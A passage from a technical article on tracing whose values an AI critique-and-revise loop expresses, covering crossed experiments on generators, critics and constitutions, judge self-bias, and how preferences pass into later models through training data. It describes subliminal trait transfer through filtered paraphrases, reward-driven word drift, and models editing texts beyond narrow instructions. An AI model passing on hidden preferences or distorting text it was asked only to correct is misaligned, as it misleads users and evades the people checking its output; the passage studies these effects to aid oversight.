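Even with high scores, these methods would not be a good guide to critique-and-revise loops. The benchmark's labels follow the earliest-step rule, so a method that reproduced them perfectly would attribute every inherited error to the generator. EMFA also has fixed rules for dividing responsibility, such as how to choose between an agent that wrote a plan and one that carried it out. To measure a critic's misses, a developer would need new labels that record them.

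*AgenTracer* also tested whether a diagnosis helps a system do better on its next attempt. Feedback from its trained model improved three agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. Feedback that GPT-4.1 wrote using CRITIC, an older critique method, instead lowered one system's accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, by 4.9% in the second round and 5.5% in the third.

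## Finding whose values the final text expresses

Suppose a loop answers a question about back pain, and the final text tells the user to see a doctor. The advice may come from a cautious model or a cautious instruction, or the symptoms may call for a doctor. One answer isn't enough to tell which. For attribution, a value is better defined as a preference that appears consistently across many texts, such as refusing a kind of request, hedging, or taking one side on questions the facts don't settle.

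If a reviser adds advice to see a doctor in the only run examined, its true rate of doing so could be as low as 5% (the lower limit with 95% confidence). If it adds the advice to 18 of 20 answers, the rate is probably above 70%. Even a high rate may only reflect the questions, because sending people with chest pain to a doctor shows medical knowledge rather than a preference. The test questions therefore need to include cases where the advice is unnecessary, such as a paper cut, so that adding it does show a preference.

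A preference can enter a loop through the generator, the critic, the reviser or the written instructions, so leaving out the instructions doesn't make the loop neutral. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) point out in *Living constitutions* that training on people's choices also gives a model values but leaves them unstated. They warn that a model without a deliberate constitution may default to the norms of the large AI companies.

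### Crossing drafts, critics and instructions

To separate the four sources, an operator can change one at a time and count how often the final texts show the preference:

1. Collect one generator's drafts for, say, 100 questions, and keep them fixed.
2. Run these drafts through the loop with different critic models, keeping the reviser and the instructions the same.
3. Repeat this with no constitution, and again with a reversed one that asks for the opposite.
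4. Change the reviser.
5. Replace the drafts with another generator's answers to the same questions, and repeat the earlier steps.

This extends the method Kim and colleagues used to test critiques, in which they changed only the feedback. If the critic does the rewriting, steps 2 and 4 become a single step.

The table shows invented results for two generators and two critics. Each figure is the share of final texts that recommend a doctor:

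| | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Effect of changing the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Generator B | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Effect of changing the generator | +10 points | +10 points | |

Here the effects of the generator and critic are additive. Switching from generator A to B adds 10 points with either critic, switching from critic 1 to 2 adds 30 points with either generator, and making both changes adds 40.

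Suppose that generator B and critic 2 produce the advice in 90% of texts instead of 60%. Changing the generator then adds 10 points with critic 1 but 40 with critic 2, and changing the critic adds 30 points with generator A but 60 with generator B. The interaction is 90 − 50 − 30 + 20 = 30 points. Perhaps generator B tends to mention warning signs, and critic 2 prompts the reviser to turn them into advice. The average effect is 25 points for the generator and 45 for the critic, but the generator doesn't add 25 points with either critic, so the operator has to report the four rates.

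Two checks are worth making before blaming an interaction on the models:

- **Scale.** Rates can't go above 100%, which can make effects look unequal. Comparing odds avoids this. If the two changes multiplied the odds independently, the last cell would be about 63%, so 90% is an interaction on either scale.
- **Sample size.** With 100 independent texts per cell, the 10-point generator effect in the first table has a margin of error of about 9 points. The 30-point interaction has a margin of about 17.

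The generator effect can be zero because the generators share a preference. If both recommend a doctor in 90% of their drafts, swapping them changes nothing. Models from different companies may well share preferences, because they learn from much of the same text.

The draft swaps by Jiang and colleagues provide a real example of such a table, although they tested length and required phrases, not values:

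| | Llama 3.1 8B revises | Gemma 2 9B revises |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's drafts | 76.2% | 33.8% |
| Gemma's drafts | 81.2% | 25.4% |

Revising Gemma's drafts instead of Llama's raises Llama's success rate by 5.0 points and lowers Gemma's by 8.4, so the average effect of −1.7 points does not describe either reviser. When Llama exchanges drafts with either of two other models, Llama again does better with the other model's drafts and the other model does worse with its own, although some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

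### Why the constitution needs reversing

Removing the constitution may not show whether it matters. In the invented results below, the constitution encourages medical referrals and the reversed one discourages them:

| | Constitution | None | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions decide | 60% | 40% | 15% |
| The model decides | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| The model agrees with the instructions | 60% | 58% | 15% |

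In the last row, deleting the constitution changes almost nothing because the model already behaves in line with it. Only reversing the constitution shows that the instructions can control the result. The reversal test can also mislead if a model refuses to apply a principle it was trained to reject, so it helps to read some of the critiques as well.

The operator can also reverse the instructions for one call at a time. In Constitutional AI, for example, the operator could reverse only the critique requests. If the final texts change, the instructions affect them at least partly through the critique.

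Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, ran a similar test on models that edit text. They told nine models to edit people's arguments and social media posts on contested topics while preserving the original voice and meaning. They scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after editing. The models shifted the opinions in consistent directions. Adding ideological viewpoints to the system prompt changed these shifts predictably. For example, a shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the added viewpoint became more conservative.

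Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited a feature on X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. On abortion, Grok's explanations were more likely to support a post's position if it was pro-life than if it was pro-choice. The researchers traced this difference to one guideline that X had given the model. Someone who compared models without varying the guidelines might have attributed the difference to Grok itself.

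### More rounds and more principles in Constitutional AI

In 2022, Bai and colleagues varied two features of the loop, though they were trying to make a model less harmful, not to trace its values. They scored the drafts and each of the four revisions with preference models, which learn from people's choices to predict the replies they would prefer. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, and helpfulness scores fell.

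That is a consistent preference in the sense used here, but the result doesn't show where it came from, because the same model filled every role and every round used a principle about harm.

Bai and colleagues then changed the number of principles in the constitution, which had no significant effect on the harmlessness score. They expected a longer list to produce more varied replies, but they didn't measure variety. The principles may still matter, because many of the 16 were similar and addressed harm in general, so a short list may give almost the same instructions as the full one. Testing their influence would require changing their content. Bai and colleagues did rewrite some principles in the later reinforcement learning stage to discourage accusatory replies. They thought the replies improved, but this was an impression from reading samples.

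The rising scores also call for caution, because some of the later gains may reflect the preference model's biases. Bai and colleagues warn that preference models are less reliable at high scores. When they read the texts, they found that the first revision had almost always removed most of the harm, and it was less clear that later ones helped. They also suspect that their preference model for helpfulness and harmlessness combined rewarded evasive replies, because the people whose choices it was trained on had been asked only which reply was more harmless.

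### What editors do to human drafts

Experiments with human drafts provide the best evidence that revisers have preferences of their own. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with one of five instructions:

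- revise the essay generally
- make only minimal edits
- fix only the grammar
- complete the essay
- expand it

They represented each version as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together, and measured how far and in which direction each revision moved the essay. The students' revisions moved essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in a common direction, into a region with no human essays. The shifts were largest when the models completed or expanded an essay, but they also appeared when the models were told to fix only the grammar.

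One student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, told to fix the grammar, reversed the comparison and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also removed "perhaps" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The new reason does not support that conclusion, so the edit may be a mistake rather than a sign that the model favours self-driving cars.

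The common direction is stronger evidence because it holds across many essays, but it may partly reflect style, which also affects this kind of measurement. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the edits moved essays towards support for self-driving cars, but they base this on reading examples and did not count the positions before and after. All the essays were on one topic.

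The expert's comments are another possible explanation, since some were about claims and evidence, and the models received them even when told to fix only grammar. But the students received the same comments and changed their essays less. The models' emotional language also changed more without the comments than with them.

In terms of a critique-and-revise loop, the experiment kept the draft and the critique fixed and changed the reviser. It shows that a reviser can push texts in a consistent direction even when its instructions are narrow and a person wrote the critique. Such a push in a loop's final texts may therefore come from the reviser rather than the critic.

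A model may also behave differently as a writer than as an editor. In a separate study by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied on it heavily than among people without access, whereas the edits to the essays on cars seemed to make them more favourable. This comparison is only suggestive, because the topics and models differed and the participants chose how much to use the model.

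Asking a reviser for its opinions doesn't reliably show an operator how its edits will shift the opinions in a text. Tsirtsis and colleagues had models write statements on the same topics as the posts they edited, then compared the opinions in those statements with the shifts their edits produced. The correlation was 0.41, so the stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in the shifts. On atheism, the models expressed positive opinions but tended to make other people's posts less favourable to it.

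Some of the shifts may reflect a general habit of writing positively rather than political opinions. In one dataset, Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable on every topic, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, except atheism. Such a habit would explain this better than support for both politicians.

### Why model drafts may give a different result

A reviser may change a human draft a lot and a model's draft very little, even if its preference is the same. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a simple formula for how an edit changes an opinion:

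f(x) = m · x + (1 − m) · ν

Here x is the opinion in the draft, ν is the opinion that the reviser leaves unchanged, and m is the fraction, between 0 and 1, of the distance between x and ν that remains after the edit.

Suppose m is 0.8 and ν is 0.7. A human draft at 0.3 moves to 0.38. A model's draft already at 0.7 doesn't move, so an experiment that used only such drafts would not reveal the reviser's preference. In a loop where one model writes and revises, the draft may often start close to ν.

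By the same formula, small edits add up over repeated revisions. After t rounds, the remaining distance from ν is m^t times the original distance. With m at 0.8, four rounds leave 41% of the difference between the writer's opinion and the reviser's, so the human draft ends at about 0.54.

Measuring the effect on drafts from the generators in question is safer than predicting it from values of m and ν estimated on human drafts. The prediction assumes that the reviser treats human and model drafts alike, which experiments with human drafts can't show. The formula is also a simplification, and Tsirtsis and colleagues use curves fitted to their data when they simulate real social networks.

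### What edits reveal about values

With enough drafts and revisions, an operator might try to work out the values behind the edits. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) addresses a closely related problem. It starts from pairs of texts and a record of which one people preferred, and looks for a short list of principles that would lead a model to make the same choices:

choose c to maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c))

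Here c is the list of principles, p_o the original choices, and p_M(c) the choices that model M makes when it applies c. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. To apply this to a loop, the operator would treat every revision as preferred to its draft.

Different principles can explain the same choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase this in English. The preferred reply is longer and asks what the two invented words mean. The person who chose it explained that the shorter reply sounded dismissive, but someone who saw only the choice could reasonably infer a preference for detail. A list of principles can therefore predict choices well without containing the reasons for them.

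Bell and colleagues deal with this by using people's written reasons as well as their choices. A loop's critiques are not necessarily an equivalent record of reasons, because the reviser might have made the same edits without them.

Edits also can't reveal a preference that the draft never violates. A critic with a strong preference against insults won't remove any if the generator never writes them. Bell and colleagues make a similar point about people comparing answers, who rarely mention a principle that the model already follows. To test whether a critic has a preference against insults, the operator has to put insults into the drafts.

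Text that the loop leaves alone is even harder to interpret. Suppose a draft says that it is better to get a dog from a shelter than from a breeder, and this claim survives in 95 of 100 runs. The loop may approve of the claim, the critic may have overlooked it, or the instructions may exclude it, for example by asking only for spelling corrections. The operator can investigate by reversing the claim, so that the draft recommends a breeder, and then adding one change at a time:

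| Test | If the reversed claim survives as often | If it survives much less often |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the claim | no preference has appeared yet | the loop favours shelters |
| Also allow changes to opinions | it was overlooked, or the loop is indifferent | the instructions had excluded it |
| Also ask the critic about this claim | the loop is probably indifferent | the critic had overlooked it |

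The original claim should go through the same tests, because a critic may object to almost anything if asked about it directly. Only a difference between the two versions shows a preference. If the reversed claim survives in 40 runs and the original in 95, the loop favours shelters. Finding out which role is responsible then requires changing the critic, reviser and instructions as before.

### When the judge shares the critic's preferences

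All these tests require someone to decide whether a text shows the preference, and with thousands of texts this is usually another model. Suppose this judge correctly labels 90% of the texts that hedge and 90% of those that don't. If the critic's true effect is 30 points, the measured effect is 24, because

measured effect = true effect × (0.9 + 0.9 − 1)

If the judge's error rates are the same in every cell, they shrink all the effects by the same proportion. Unequal error rates are worse because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose two critics both lead to hedging in 50% of texts, but the judge has the same habits as critic 2 and classifies some of its hedges as normal writing. If the judge misses 10% of the hedged texts with critic 1 and 40% with critic 2, the measured rates are 45% and 30%, and the 15-point difference is entirely due to the judge.

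A judge that scores quality can be misleading in a different way. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured self-bias, meaning how much higher a model scores its own text than the text deserves. In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice and then revised the translation twice. A score of 0 is perfect and −25 is the worst possible:

| Version | Human score | GPT-4's score |
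|---|---|---|
| Draft | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | −12 | −10 |
| Second revision | −11 | 0 |

GPT-4 eventually found no errors in the translation, even though the translation hadn't improved. A graduate student rated 50 translations before and after ten rounds and found no measurable improvement, but over those rounds GPT-4's average self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6.

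Part of this increase may arise because the loop accepted a revision only if the model's own score went up, which favours revisions that the model overrates by chance. If all 11 versions were equally good and the scores contained random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average, even if the model had no preference for its own writing. An operator can reduce this error by scoring the final text again in a new call.

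The result of another experiment by Xu and colleagues is harder to explain by chance. They had three models paraphrase 100 translations by a different system. The translations got worse, but the models tended to score them higher, so the scores became more inflated. A reviser also puts text into its own words, so a judge based on the same model may rate the revision too highly even if it adds nothing new.

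Later work suggests that much of the apparent self-preference is poor judgement. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases where a judge compared its own inferior answer with a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks the other model's inferior answer)

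On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The rest varied widely by model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B's preference for its own wrong answers fell from 35.5% to 0.3 points after the subtraction. For Llama 3.3 70B it fell from 65.4% to 23.3 points, still a large bias.

Matching can also help with values, although questions about values usually have no right answer to match on. People can instead pick texts from each of two critics, choosing ones that hedge to the same degree, and the operator can check whether the judge labels both sets alike.

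Hiding who wrote the text is probably not enough, because a judge can share a critic's preferences without knowing whose text it is reading. Labels themselves may have little effect. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed earlier judgements, and presenting them as its own rather than someone else's changed its accuracy by at most 0.8 points, though this result covers only one model and task.

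A judge may also mistake a change in wording for a change in values. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that rewriting a political statement without changing its meaning can change how a model judges its stance. Larger models reversed their judgements less often but shifted to neutral or uncertain more often. An operator can measure this error by having the judge label paraphrases of the draft that people have confirmed keep its meaning. If the judge's labels shift by 10 points on these paraphrases, a 12-point shift on the revisions is poor evidence that the values changed.

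The best safeguard is to have people label a random sample of texts from every combination of generator, critic and constitution, without telling them which combination produced each text. Clear questions make this easier, because the answer to "Does the text recommend a doctor?" depends less on the labeller's own values than the answer to "Is the text too cautious?" If these labels show that the judge's error rates differ between combinations, the operator can correct each combination's results separately before comparing them.

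## Keeping track of authorship when revisions become training data

Developers often train the next generator on a loop's revisions. The new generator then writes in its first drafts what the old reviser had to add, and this material appears in the new loop's log as the generator's. That is correct as a record of which call wrote the words, but an operator has to go back to the training data to find out where they came from.

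### How a revision becomes a draft

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to produce each revision y1 when it receives the task x. It minimises the average of

−log p_new(y1|x)

over the training set. Earlier, p(y|x) stood for the probability that the generator drafts a text y, and q(y|x) for the probability that the whole loop returns it. With enough data and a perfect fit, fine-tuning on the loop's output gives p_new = q, so the new generator does alone what the old generator and reviser did together. Nothing in p_new marks which part of q the old reviser supplied. If the training set leaves out the critiques, as in Constitutional AI, the stated reasons for the changes disappear too.

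Other developers train on preference pairs that rank the revision above the draft. A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log σ(β · (Δ1 − Δ0))

Here Δ1 is the rise in the log-probability of the revision since training began, Δ0 is the same quantity for the draft, β is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the draft and the revision open with the same three sentences, those sentences add equal amounts to Δ1 and Δ0 and cancel out, so the training signal starts at the first word the reviser changed. Training on preference pairs therefore concentrates more on the reviser's changes than plain fine-tuning does, including changes nobody requested. It also trains the new generator not to write what the reviser deleted.

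Take the phrase "consider a shelter before a breeder" in answers about getting a dog. Suppose that the first generator writes it in 2% of drafts, that the reviser adds it to half of the drafts that lack it and never removes it, and that a new generator trained on the revisions reproduces their rate exactly:

| | First round | Second round, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with the phrase | 2% | 51% |
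| Texts to which the reviser adds it | 49% | 24.5% |
| Final texts with the phrase | 51% | 75.5% |
| Share of these that the log labels "kept" | 4% | 68% |

In the second round's log, about two thirds of the occurrences are attributed to the generator. But 49 of the 51 points in the new drafts come from the first round's reviser, so the original generator's habit accounts for only about 2 of the final 75.5 points. Replaying the second round would give the same attribution as the log, because the new generator writes the phrase without help. Removing the critic at this stage would still leave the phrase in half of the answers.

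*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) documents a real case in which ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later found that users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, a reward meant to encourage that personality had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

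During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the personality, used the words even more than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found many examples of them in its fine-tuning data. The company attributes the increase to a feedback loop in which rewarded answers became training examples. This is plausible, but the company reports no comparison run without those examples, so their share of the increase is unknown. The reward only scored finished answers, so a critic can shape the next generator's drafts without writing anything.

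### A preference that no sentence contains

An operator can search the training data for "goblin", but some preferences pass from one model to another without any such word in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model that "loved" owls (the teacher) write sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a second model (the student) on them. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal far more often, an effect they call subliminal learning.

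Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested something much closer to a reviser. Their teacher reworded sentences and had to keep the meaning:

1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes work. It also wrote 1,000 that disparage dolphins and 1,000 that disparage eagles.
2. GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased each sentence many times, with strict instructions to preserve its intent. In one condition, a system prompt told the model that it loved a particular animal and should imbue its answers with that love. In the neutral condition, it had no system prompt.
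3. A judge model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded everything at 0.95 or below. For the unrelated sentences they also discarded any paraphrase with a telltale word, such as "ocean" or "swim" for dolphins.
4. They fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases per condition, going through the set ten times.
5. They asked each student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

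The table shows how many percentage points more often a student named the animal when its teacher loved that animal than when its teacher was neutral. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences that disparage the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1* | +18.1* |
| Eagle | +11.1* | +12.8* |
| Owl | +3.6 | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6* | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1* | not tested |

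After training on thousands of sentences about how unpleasant dolphins are, the student named dolphins in about 52% of its answers. The neutral teacher's student, trained on paraphrases of the same sentences, named them in 34.4%, close to the untrained model's 31.8%. Frequent mention of dolphins therefore doesn't explain the shift.

Some affection still passed the filter. One accepted paraphrase changed dolphins "competing violently" for mates to "passionately vying" for them. Gisler and colleagues had a second judge rescore the dolphin paraphrases, then read the ones it rejected. They found only 7 cases of softened or reversed sentiment among roughly 2,200. At that rate, the 10,000 training examples would contain about 30 such cases, which are unlikely to produce an 18-point shift. No person checked the rest, so subtler differences in meaning remain possible.

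The significance tests are also limited because they measure only how much the result varies between questions. Each condition had only one student, so the tests don't show how much the shift would vary with a new set of paraphrases. The two large effects are probably real, but the small ones for wolves and elephants are much less certain.

Tracing passages claim by claim would miss all of this. If each original sentence counts as a draft and its paraphrase as the revision, the tracer would label almost every claim "reworded" and none "added unasked", and would credit the content entirely to whoever wrote the originals. Those labels would be correct, but the love of dolphins would still have come from the paraphraser. That preference exists only as a statistical pattern in thousands of word choices, so the question of which sentence contains it may have no answer. It has no effect until someone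 trains a model on the paraphrases.

### The dispute over how it works

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that most of the effect comes from a single steering vector, a fixed direction that pushes a model's behaviour one way when someone adds it to the model's internal activations. They measure the teacher's vector as

v_teacher = average over prompts x of [h(trait instruction + x) − h(neutral instruction + x)]

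where h(·) is the model's activation after reading the text in brackets. Training on the teacher's output shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers left the trait instruction in place but removed v_teacher while the teacher was writing, its output had almost no effect on students. When they removed the instruction and added the vector, the output again passed on the trait. Cancelling the learned direction in a trained student removed over half of the effect, so the vector isn't the whole explanation.

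Blank and colleagues also replicated the paraphrase result with a different model (Llama 3.1 8B), a different animal (tigers) and a public dataset of instructions and answers. The replication matters because the original experiment used one small commercial model. Their account predicts which preferences will pass to the student. In 16 tests with animals, the four preferences that steering couldn't induce at all never passed.

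Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are more sceptical. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W0 alone and learns a small correction:

W = W0 + (α/r) · B · A

B and A are thin matrices, α is a scaling constant, and the rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. The effect on students was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent when the researchers trained all of the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with a prompt that called the student ChatGPT, named wolves in 97.9% of answers with that same prompt, 13.0% with an empty prompt, and 0.9% with the model's usual prompt.

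The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences when they trained all the weights. They attribute this to the student learning the vector too weakly for it to show. The groups' results differ on Llama 3.1, where Blank and colleagues saw an effect and Nief and colleagues did not. Neither group can determine what happened in the GPT-4.1 nano experiment, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

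"Artifact" seems to describe how students learn better than it describes the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered prompts naming the teacher's animal from datasets that had no effect on ordinary LoRA students. When they trained only the student's embedding matrix, the table that converts tokens into numbers, some models that had shown no effect began to show one. A set of revisions can therefore carry the signal even if one training method fails to pick it up. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, locate the signal in "divergence tokens", about 5% to 18% of the total, where teachers with different biases would write different things. Rephrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the effect.

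### Does the critic need to share the generator's base model?

Cloud and colleagues originally reported that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student come from the same base model. According to the steering-vector account, this is because different models represent the same concept by different directions.

Later results make the condition look more like a strong tendency. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training two students, one Qwen and one Llama, on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer between small models that differ in their starting weights, training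 data or architecture. Traits appear to transfer between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, perhaps because the meaning of prose is harder to filter out.

For a rewriting critic whose revisions will train the next generator, the accounts have different implications:

| Account | Critic with the generator's base model | Critic from another family |
|---|---|---|
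| A shared base model is necessary | its preferences can pass on through wording alone | only preferences visible in the text pass on |
| Steering vector | passes on preferences that act like a steering vector, mainly under LoRA | little passes on through wording |
| LoRA artefact | depends on the rank and the prompts, and disappears if all weights are trained | not tested |
| Later tests between models | strong effect | usually weak, but not zero |

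A loop is most exposed when it uses one model in every role and then trains that model on its revisions. The critic's constitution is an instruction much like "you love dolphins", so a broad principle, such as caution, might affect the wording of revisions on topics where it is irrelevant. This is a guess, since none of these studies tested a constitution. Switching to a critic from another family would probably weaken the hidden route, but it would not stop preferences the critic states openly, like the one for shelters.

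An advising critic is a different case because the reviser chooses the words. The critic's preferences would have to influence the reviser through the critique, and none of these experiments included that step.

### A lineage record for each training text

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data came from, since inspecting its content isn't enough. For a loop, the full log described earlier is the starting point, but it covers a single run. A lineage record connects runs across rounds of training. For each training text, it should contain:

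- an identifier for the run that produced the text, which leads to that run's full log
- the version used (the draft or a particular revision) and, in a preference pair, whether it was the preferred text
- an identifier for the dataset that trained each model in the loop
- the filters the text passed, and what they removed from the rest of the set
- the models later trained on the text, and how many times each of them saw it

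Ordinary logs lack the dataset identifiers. With them, an operator who finds the shelter phrase in 51% of new drafts can look up the generator's training data, compare it with the earlier drafts, and find the phrase in 51% of the training data and 2% of the earlier drafts. This requires only storage and a text search. Tracing usually ends at a base model whose developer hasn't published its training data.

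The record can't link a sentence in a new draft to a single training text, because the generator learned from all of them together. It also can't reveal a preference that the texts don't express. If a new generator prefers dolphins but its training data hardly mentions them, the operator can use the record to find which model wrote the data, but then has to test that model for the same preference.

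If the records are missing, Hu and colleagues' method may recover part of them. It searches for the system prompt that would have made a given model most likely to write the dataset. In tests on four sets of number sequences, it identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also worked on preference data that a biased model had selected but not written. But the operator needs to know or guess which model wrote the texts, and the search hasn't been tried on the output of a critique-and-revise loop.

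### Training matched students

To find out what a critic actually passes on, an operator can train several copies of one base model on different versions of the same texts. All of the students get the same questions, the same number of examples and the same settings. In this invented case, the test is how often each student recommends a shelter:

| Trained on | Recommends a shelter |
|---|---|
| nothing (the base model) | 4% |
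| drafts | 5% |
| revisions with critic 1 | 45% |
| revisions of the same drafts with critic 2 | 15% |

| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and base model | +1 point | the effect of training on the generator's own text | one student |
| Critic 1 and drafts | +40 points | everything that revision changed, including claims, deletions, length and wording | one student |
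| Critic 1 and critic 2 | +30 points | the choice of critic | one student, and a new critique and revision of every draft |

The other 10 points of critic 1's effect also appear with critic 2. They may come from the reviser, the instructions, or a preference the two critics share. The operator can separate these sources by changing one at a time, as before.

The 30 points reflect both the content of the revisions and their wording. To separate these effects, the operator can remove every question for which any version mentions shelters or breeders, then retrain the students on the rest. If the critic 1 student still recommends shelters more often, something other than the explicit advice is passing on the preference. A stricter test is to have each critic only paraphrase the drafts, as in the dolphin experiment.

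Abilities may need the same test. *Beyond Owls* (2026) compared student models trained on answers to general instructions. The datasets differed only in whether the model that wrote the answers had been trained to count letters. The student trained on that model's answers got better at counting letters, while the control student stayed at the base model's level of 26.6%. A new generator's skill could therefore also come from an earlier reviser.

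Getting any of three details wrong can easily spoil the comparison. The students need the same fine-tuning method as the real generator, because LoRA students may show a transfer that wouldn't occur if the developer trained all the weights. They also need the system prompt the generator will have when deployed, or an effect like the wolf student's could go unnoticed. Finally, the test has to cover related preferences. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that in 678 of 900 cases another trait increased more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that liked emerald made its student favour green. Similarly, a critic that prefers shelters might produce a generator that is hostile to pet shops.

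Chance is the main expense. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the data mattered much more than the seed used in training, so retraining on the same revisions would understate the noise. The operator has to run the loop again for each repeat. At the scale of the dolphin experiment, with 10,000 texts per student, three repeats of the three trained students would take:

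- 30,000 drafts, 60,000 critiques and 60,000 revisions, or 150,000 model calls
- nine fine-tuning runs of ten passes each, in which the students see 900,000 examples in total
- 90,000 test answers for a single preference, and 10,000 more for the base model

This is practical for small models and short texts, but most developers couldn't repeat the full training of a large generator nine times. They can instead train smaller students on a sample of the data, though the real generator may learn something different. It makes sense to count the phrase in the drafts and revisions first, and to train matched students only for preferences that the counts don't explain.
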